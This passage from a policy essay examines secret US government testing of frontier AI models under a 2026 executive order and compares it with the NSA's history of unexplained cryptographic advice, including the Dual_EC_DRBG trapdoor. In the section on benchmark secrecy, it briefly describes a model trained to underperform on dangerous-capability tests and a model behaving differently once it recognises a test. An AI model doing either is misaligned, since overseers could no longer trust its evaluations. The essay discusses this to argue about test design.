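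These cases are good evidence that a closed circle of experts can repeat the same mistake many times, and that letting outsiders buy and attack the product helps. They do not prove that publishing the catalogue would have helped. Its readers are among the best attackers, and a thief would find it very useful.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would slow American AI companies, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks with the White House and NIST.

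The first was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and here the tasks would presumably include finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They may share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

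The order gives the decision to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the President's cybersecurity adviser), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording is a little loose, because the only "determination" in the order's preceding sentence is the choice of the threshold. Most readers, including the critic Hickok, take the director to rule on individual models as well. Someone has to make those rulings, and the order names nobody else.

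The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under agreed rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

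The 30 days in the second item are counted back from the model's release to selected organisations, not from its public release, as many news reports said. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The public would get it later, on a date the order leaves open.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, so a company that ignores the whole scheme breaks no rule in the order. But the clause does not limit the government's other powers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the American advocacy group's lawsuit, says that on 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within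 ninety minutes. It adds that nobody had used this export authority to control access to an AI model before. The bureau first let only government-approved partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June.

A developer deciding whether to volunteer in July would have had that episode in mind. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expected gentler pressure, with voluntary terms gradually becoming the standard of care that customers and courts look for. They also noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can for a federal standard.

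The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order never defines a covered frontier model. It said the review could miss something if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short. It also warned that the government would be collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, which would attract attackers.

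### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not say what was in it, and no public text has appeared since. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), policymakers and others had expected to see the details, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that material being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone.

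The next day the White House went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, whereas Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both reports could be true if the three companies had read an early draft but not the final text. Semafor also noted that uninvited companies would be in the awkward position of deciding whether to join a scheme they could not read.

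Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would be stored in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

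This definition is hard to reconcile with the order. A classified score on hacking tasks is a fixed threshold, so more models will meet it as AI improves. "State of the art" moves with the best models, so a system that qualified in August might not qualify by December, even if it were just as good at hacking. Perhaps a model has to meet both tests, or perhaps the phrase only tells companies whether to ask about their models, but a developer that was not part of the discussions can't find out which.

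The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they have been released. ExecutiveGov reported that the White House had told leading developers about this exclusion. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to avoid hampering American open models, and the government could hardly ask a Chinese company for a preview. On security grounds alone, though, a check before release is most useful for open models, because a developer can never recall published weights but can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers.

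The scheme seems to be in use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that it took place. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not say whether the pre-release scheme was fully running.

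A lawsuit incidentally produced better evidence. Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmark or thresholds, only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the way the government grants access. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

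One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the order. The other 28 are messages sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September. They identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received. It appears that laboratories propose customers and officials approve them, and that this began more than a month before the framework was finished.

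The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which by law covers only properly classified information. Yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. An agency may classify a document after someone requests it, but only one document at a time and with the personal involvement of senior officials. That may have happened here, or a few lines of the seven pages may have been classified from the start. In its letter, the government also said that disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the three classification levels in Executive Order 13526. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this by early November.

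Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary. His complaint is stronger against the framework than against the benchmark, because reading how the government will protect a company's trade secrets wouldn't help anyone cheat on a hacking test. The framework's most sensitive part is probably the list of partners, which a thief could use to work out where else to look for an unreleased model, but the government could have redacted it.

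### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, CAISI, a civilian centre at NIST since renamed CAISSI, tested AI models and published its findings. Within about a week of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which the Hindustan Times carried.

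The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross to gain more say over testing, and complained that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. White House officials also made the centre take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

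Five months later, the instruction still seemed to be in force. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress began asking in August why the safety reports had stopped.

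The centre still publishes general guidance. In October it published the ten practices on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It no longer publishes assessments of named models, so customers can read the government's advice on how to test a model but not the results of the government's own tests.

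The AI scheme is more secretive than either of its predecessors. TEMPEST has a public list of certified products and smart cards have public certificates, but the government publishes no list of covered frontier models. The office that used to publish results on the same companies' products has stopped doing so.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The accord is separate from the missing framework and covers a different kind of check, though both are voluntary and involve many of the same companies.

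The accord calls on each company to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to verify that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists hacking and biological and chemical weapons among the risks to be monitored. Published accounts of the accord do not mention the classified benchmark, the NSA or the 30-day review. Under the accord, the companies and their auditors do the checking, and the government does no testing.

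Trump posted the accord on his social network the day it was signed and called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It has no penalties. It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026).

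Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration's AI task force met the six signatories in early December and announced a timetable. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees should also aim to meet by then.

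The accord could still fill part of the gap left by the centre's silence. If the auditors publish their findings, customers will again have an outside opinion of particular models, but nothing in the reported text requires the auditors to publish.

### Whether the benchmark should be secret

The main argument for secrecy is that a test stops working once the people being tested have seen it. If an AI model's training text includes a test's questions and answers, the model can score well without having the ability being tested. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that sells test and training data, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Governments therefore need tests that no model has been trained on.

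A developer might want its model to look safer than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, so as to avoid a 30-day review. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail or refuse them while leaving it able to do very similar ones. A model might also recognise a published test by itself and behave differently from usual. Developers have little incentive to hide a model's abilities at present because the review is voluntary, but the incentive would become strong if Congress made the review compulsory.

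The second argument, which Hickok concedes, is that a published benchmark would show attackers what the government can detect. A Semafor columnist went further. He acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, but thought the scheme's real purpose was to give the government a head start in learning what AI can do in cyber attack and defence, knowledge it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubted that there was much to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

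The car comparison supports both sides of the argument over secret tests. Car makers design for published crash tests. In 2012 an American insurers' institute began testing collisions at the front corner on the driver's side, and makers strengthened that corner. When the institute tried the passenger side of seven small SUVs in 2016, all of which had good ratings for the driver, only one did equally well. The institute responded by adding a passenger-side test, which it also published. This approach works for cars because lamp posts, unlike hackers, don't adapt to published results.

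The case for secrecy is therefore sound for the tasks themselves, but not for everything around them. Scale and CAISI kept their chemistry benchmark away from models but told the public that it has 600 questions, which fields they cover, and that the best of about 30 models got roughly 67 per cent right. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a platform in July that grades AI models on data they have not seen. Neither the benchmark nor the platform needed to be classified. The smart card laboratories similarly have a public scoring table and a private catalogue of methods.

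Keeping the tasks secret from developers is also hard. If the NSA tests a model through the company's own service, the questions pass through the company's computers and may stay in its logs. The agency can avoid this by running a copy of the model on its own machines, but the developer then has to hand over the model's weights. Even then, every verdict reveals something about the threshold. A company that submits three models and learns that only the strongest is covered knows that the threshold lies between the two strongest, and it can run its own hacking tests on both to estimate where.

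Critics focus on what outsiders cannot check. Hickok writes that smaller companies, researchers and journalists have no way to know what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. A developer's own staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack clearances. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, which examined the secret nuclear threat description in 2006.

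Consistency is the most serious of these points. Suppose two models perform about equally and the NSA director designates only one. He may have a good technical reason, or the company that lost out may have quarrelled with the White House. Outsiders could not tell which, and the company could not prove it either, because it would not know its rival's score. TEMPEST certification has the same weakness in principle, but only the sale of a shielded computer is at stake, and the NSA has little reason to favour one product over another.

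Mingyan Liu makes a related argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outsider is qualified to catch his mistakes. She would keep the benchmark classified but have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess it. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but she considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and government contracts.

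This would be a clear improvement, and it answers the objection that any outside check would expose the test. The assessors would be independent of AI companies, since their government agreements restrict outside work, but not very independent of the NSA. The Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, pays for most of the centres she suggests, and one of them, a communications and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA. The smart card evaluators were also competent, cleared of conflicts on paper and closely connected with each other, and they missed the Infineon flaw about 80 times.

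Roche found that flaw because he could buy the product. Once an AI model is on sale, outside researchers can similarly run their own hacking tests on it and publish the scores. If they also knew which models the NSA had designated, they could see whether its decisions tracked hacking ability at all, though they would not learn its threshold. Naming each designated model on the day it goes on sale would reveal very little about the test, because by then the 30 days are over and anyone with an account can find out what the model can do.

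## A public standard with secret reasons: cryptography

Outsiders can examine a published cipher far more closely than a secret AI benchmark, but the NSA has often withheld its reasons for wanting particular design choices. The agency protects the American government's communications and also reads other countries'. A flaw that only the NSA knows about helps it read them, so anyone who receives its unexplained advice on ciphers has to work out whether the advice is meant to protect communications or make them easier to read.

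### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher that banks and government offices could use for unclassified data, and IBM offered one. The bureau had few cryptographers of its own, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. It published the result in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles 64 bits of data at a time with a 56-bit key. In each of sixteen rounds, it mixes half of the data with part of the key, then uses eight fixed tables called S-boxes to replace each group of six bits with four. The rest of DES is so regular that without these tables an attacker could find the key by solving a set of simple equations. The bureau published the tables, but neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen the numbers.

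Some cryptographers suspected that the tables hid a pattern that would let the NSA read DES messages. They also disliked the short key. An earlier IBM design had used 128 bits, and every bit removed halves the work of trying all the keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about a day.

People at IBM disagreed about what the NSA had done. Alan Konheim recalled sending the S-boxes to Washington and getting different ones back, while Walter Tuchman, who led the team, insisted that the NSA had not dictated "a single wire". A Senate inquiry reported in 1978 that the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but found no improper tampering. According to the NSA's internal history, released decades later, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted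 64 bits, and they compromised on 56.

The tables turned out to be good. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli researchers, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits and tracks how the difference changes. If a table turns one particular input difference into one particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can follow it through the rounds and work out part of the key. There are 32 pairs of six-bit inputs with any given difference, and the designers of DES had allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. When Biham and Shamir replaced the tables with random ones, the cipher became much weaker. Their best attack on the real DES required the victim to encrypt about 140 trillion blocks of text chosen by the attacker.

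Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained the coincidence in 1994. IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had agreed with the NSA to keep the design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. So the NSA did have a hidden reason for the design, and the design made DES users safer.

The critics were right about the key's length, though. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had helped to strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the keys, and that attack favours whoever has the biggest computers, which in 1977 probably meant the NSA. A bank could have spotted this weakness in 1977 from the key's length, but it had no way to tell that the tables were protecting it.

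### The 1981 review of research papers

Keeping the design rules secret hid the attack only until an outsider discovered it, and by the late 1970s universities had begun to study ciphers seriously. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that export law might cover papers at its conferences. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had applied to patent, but lifted the order after protests.

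Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, tried to settle the dispute. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group. The group considered legally requiring researchers to submit papers, but in 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary submission instead. Davida, who was a member, dissented.

Authors would send the NSA a manuscript on cryptography at about the time they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask them to change a passage or hold the paper back, and would explain why as far as it could. Authors and journals were free to refuse. Many authors took part for some years, and the agency seldom objected to a paper.

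When the NSA did object, it was in an awkward position, because a mathematician asked to remove a theorem would learn that the theorem mattered. She also had to decide whether to comply when the agency might not be able to tell her its real reasons. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast software encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

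The arrangement also rested on the assumption that most of the important work would be American. But Biham and Shamir were at an Israeli institute when they published the attack that the NSA had kept secret for sixteen years.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key and therefore about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. The government published the chip's purpose and general workings but classified the cipher as Secret.

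Clipper also gave police access to encrypted calls. Each chip contained a unique key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. With every call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call. The government classified Skipjack partly because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a phone that used it without the police access.

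The government asked five outside experts, including Tuchman from the DES team, to examine the classified Skipjack design. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut attack, or by trying every key within the next 30 to 40 years. They also said that its strength did not depend on its secrecy. But they had only a few weeks and relied a good deal on the NSA's own evaluations.

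The first public failure was in a checksum, not the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that a receiving chip accepted the extra block if its 16-bit checksum was correct. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on the equipment he tested, and it gave the user Skipjack's full protection with a block the police couldn't open. Few people bought Clipper phones, mostly because of objections to the police access.

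The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, when the Pentagon wanted software versions of it. Biham, Shamir and their colleagues posted a first analysis within about a day. Within months they had an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has publicly broken the full cipher, so the five experts' conclusion about shortcut attacks has held. But they were too optimistic about how long the key would remain adequate. NIST stopped approving Skipjack for encryption after 2010, seventeen years after their report.

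The experts' review honestly assessed the cipher's strength, but it settled less than the government had hoped because most objectors wanted to know who would hold the spare keys and what else might be wrong with the system.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys made from them. In June 2006 NIST published four methods for generating random numbers. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others.

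The method uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, which a computer can do quickly even for an enormous number. No known computer could work backwards from the original point and the result to find the number. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, without explaining where Q came from. The method fails if somebody chose Q so as to know a secret number d for which P = dQ.

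1. The generator holds a secret number. At each step it multiplies P by that number and keeps the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, s.
2. It computes sQ and puts out that point's horizontal coordinate, without the first 16 of its 256 bits.
3. An attacker who sees this output tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and one of them gives him the point sQ.
4. He multiplies that point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, he now has the point from which the generator will take its next secret number, and can predict everything that follows.

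Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this at a conference in August 2007. They said they did not know whether anyone had d. Nobody could check, because nobody could compute d from P and Q. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to pass the government's validation.

Emails that NIST later released show that one of its staff asked about Q in 2004. A contractor working on the standard answered that Q was in essence a public key for some random private key. He wrote that someone had suggested choosing Q in a way that would have ruled out a hidden d, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

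In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times linked this effort to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST told people within days to stop using the method and removed it from the standard in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its software. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

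The agency has never admitted to having d, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. In 2015 its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, called its continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable. A later case showed that the design was dangerous no matter who held the number. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that Juniper had used the method with a different Q, and that the intruder had replaced that Q with another in 2012. The intruder could probably read the traffic of Juniper's customers, who included American government agencies.

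### The NSA's secret and public algorithms

The NSA uses two families of algorithms. It designs and classifies one family, which it has called Suite A, for its most sensitive traffic. In 2005 it announced Suite B, a public set built from NIST standards. Anyone can program the public algorithms from the published documents, but a company that builds Suite A equipment needs clearances, as a maker of TEMPEST equipment does.

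A classified cipher can still satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, and the secrecy gives the NSA two advantages. An opponent must obtain a machine before he can begin to study the cipher, and foreign governments can't copy a good American design to protect their own communications from the NSA. But secrecy also means that far fewer people look for mistakes in the cipher.

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to algorithms that can withstand quantum computers, which could break most current public-key cryptography if anyone builds a large enough one. It advised users who had not yet adopted Suite B's elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. This surprised people, because the agency had been promoting those curves for a decade and no such computer was close. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes collected theories about the NSA's reasons in their paper *A Riddle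 Wrapped in an Enigma*. Some people thought the NSA had found a way to break elliptic curves, and others thought it knew of secret progress on quantum computers. The agency might simply have been planning ahead.

### What CNSA 2.0 requires

The public list is now the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0, which the NSA announced in 2022. It covers national security systems, and the agency says in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that it is not dictating to anyone else. The list still constrains vendors that sell to this market, because a commercial product that uses other algorithms cannot be used to protect these systems without the NSA's written agreement. High-grade equipment follows separate documents.

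| Task | Algorithm and setting | Type of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Secret-key cipher |
| Agreeing on a key with a stranger | ML-KEM-1024 | Lattices |
| Digital signatures of any kind | ML-DSA-87 | Lattices |
| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS | Hash functions |
| Fingerprinting data | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Hash functions |
| Checks inside a vendor's own hardware | SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 also allowed | Hash functions |

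A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint that is hard to forge. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on how hard it is to find the grid point nearest to a given position.

New equipment for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. According to Stern's slides, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (2026), all equipment should support quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030 and all systems should use it by 2031. Some product lines may get their own dates. Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 sets a separate timetable for the rest of the government. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reported that the most important of these systems must switch to quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant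 signatures by the end of 2031. For many organisations that is about five years earlier than before.

The order puts keys first because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, but cannot go back and forge a signature on a connection that has already closed. Replacing signatures is harder to finish. If 99 per cent of a network's devices have switched to new keys, about 98 per cent of conversations are safe from eavesdropping, because both ends must have switched and 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98. But an impostor needs only one identity that still relies on an old signature, so Stern argues that a network gains almost no protection against impersonation until no such identity remains.

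The NSA explains many of its choices. It wants firmware signatures switched first because a device often can't change the algorithm that checks its firmware, and it prefers ML-DSA to Falcon because programmers are more likely to make dangerous mistakes with Falcon. But on the most important question, how strong the algorithms are, it says only that it performed "its own analysis" and considers them appropriate for long-term use. It also excludes SLH-DSA, a NIST signature standard that doesn't depend on lattices. It gives no specific reason, though it says elsewhere that a longer list would make it harder for products to work together.

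This case still differs greatly from Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST chose these algorithms through a public contest that began in 2016 and drew entries and attacks from around the world. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Readers who ignore the NSA's analysis can instead rely on years of published attempts to break the algorithms.

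### The warning of 2 December 2026

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, working separately and testing unreleased models, discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks with the Trump administration had been under way since the summer and that Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

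The public first heard about a different discovery, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves, and that lattices without the extra structure used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA now looked more secure, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

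Two days later the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to CNSA 2.0 immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography now in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, were a significant threat. When it first announced CNSA 2.0, the NSA had told owners not to put the new algorithms on mission networks until the official testing programmes had vetted them.

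iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes the six-step advisory that gave the practical instructions. Organisations should start by listing everywhere they use cryptography, from websites to wi-fi and staff log-ins. They should set up new certificate authorities, the services that vouch for identities on a network, then reissue certificates and re-sign their software with the new algorithms. They should also move web servers to TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures web connections, and isolate and monitor anything that can't change. The NSA described upgrading servers as one of the quickest improvements, because it often requires only a change of settings.

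On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but did not say which, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted. After assessing the matter with the companies, the agencies concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI abilities in time.

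The two messages were compatible, although they sounded contradictory. Replacing cryptography takes years, and adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a threat that is several years off can justify starting now. Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat is also quite a narrow claim. It would still be true if an attacker with a huge amount of computing power could break one valuable key this month.

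Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two laboratories, issued their own supporting statement. Some of them knew more than they could disclose. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he couldn't give all the details yet, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

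Outsiders had to guess why the NSA had issued its warning. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported two possible explanations from the investor Nic Carter. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind today's public-key cryptography, or the NSA was worried about Anthropic's lattice paper. The second explanation would have cast doubt on the algorithms the NSA was telling people to adopt.

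### The request to pause, and the statement of 5 December

Reports then appeared that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a somewhat looser request that only small, tightly defined teams do this work and coordinate closely with the agency. It also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the Financial Times that the discovery "is new" and "is valid". He was the first to confirm it from outside the United States, and he too saw no immediate danger.

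The NSA had few ways to compel the companies because the classification order does not cover their privately funded discoveries, so it had to ask, as it had asked mathematicians after 1981. But after the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic, the request may not have seemed entirely voluntary. VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every laboratory had paused.

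On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause and defended testing their models' abilities before release, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), which carried the AFP news agency's report, took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running such tests.

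The statement ruled out Carter's second explanation and made the first much more likely. The new standards replace public-key systems that rely on two problems: splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and the backwards calculation on points that protected Dual_EC_DRBG. If the new standards are safe because they "rely on different math principles", the weakness is probably in one or both of those problems.

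Another clue is that the NSA's advisory lets servers that cannot run TLS 1.3 fall back on the older CNSA 1.0 algorithms for now. Those use the same two problems with larger numbers, so the agency apparently thinks the larger sizes will stay secure for a while. Both inferences could be wrong, but any competent foreign intelligence service will have drawn them too, and the laboratories and officials presumably accepted that when they agreed on the wording.

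The White House repeated the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who praised their cooperation. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. A plainer statement on 2 December that the lattice standards were unaffected would have prevented some of this and told an attacker little, since the NSA was recommending those standards anyway. According to VandeHei, the NSA had issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which may be why the explanation came three days after the advice.

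### Which unexplained advice people could rely on

Users who can't learn the reasons for a standard are best protected when they can attack it. DES gained its reputation this way. Cryptographers spent fifteen years failing to find the trapdoor they suspected, and then discovered what its tables were for. Coppersmith's explanation mattered less than those failures, because by then nobody had to rely on his word.

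Open publication isn't always enough, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed. The full method was public, and outsiders found the danger within about a year, but they could not determine by studying it whether anyone held d. The designers could have resolved the doubt by showing how they had generated Q, which would have been easy if they had done it honestly. Refusing to explain a number that could contain a trapdoor is therefore much more suspicious than refusing to explain a table whose behaviour anyone can measure.

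The NSA protects its own government's secrets with the algorithms it recommends, which is decent evidence that they have no ordinary weakness, since an enemy might find it too. But it is poor evidence against a trapdoor that opens only with a secret number, because the agency could believe its own systems were safe as long as nobody stole the number. Juniper's customers learned that an intruder could instead install a new trapdoor and keep its secret number.

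The December 2026 advice is better than this, although its reasons are secret. The recommended algorithms came out of a public contest and contain no unexplained constant like Q. Some cryptographers still distrust the NSA's influence on NIST, and Daniel Bernstein, one of the best known, sued for records of the two agencies' contacts. But sceptics can protect themselves, because the TLS 1.3 methods the NSA points to pair a lattice algorithm with a conventional one, and an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. If the secret reasons turn out to be exaggerated, organisations will have paid early for a change they had to make by about 2031 anyway.

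OpenAI and Anthropic also said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Spending money on that schedule is better evidence than the opinion of the five Skipjack reviewers, who risked only their reputations. But both companies have some financial interest in the migration, because they sell AI systems that other firms will use to carry it out.

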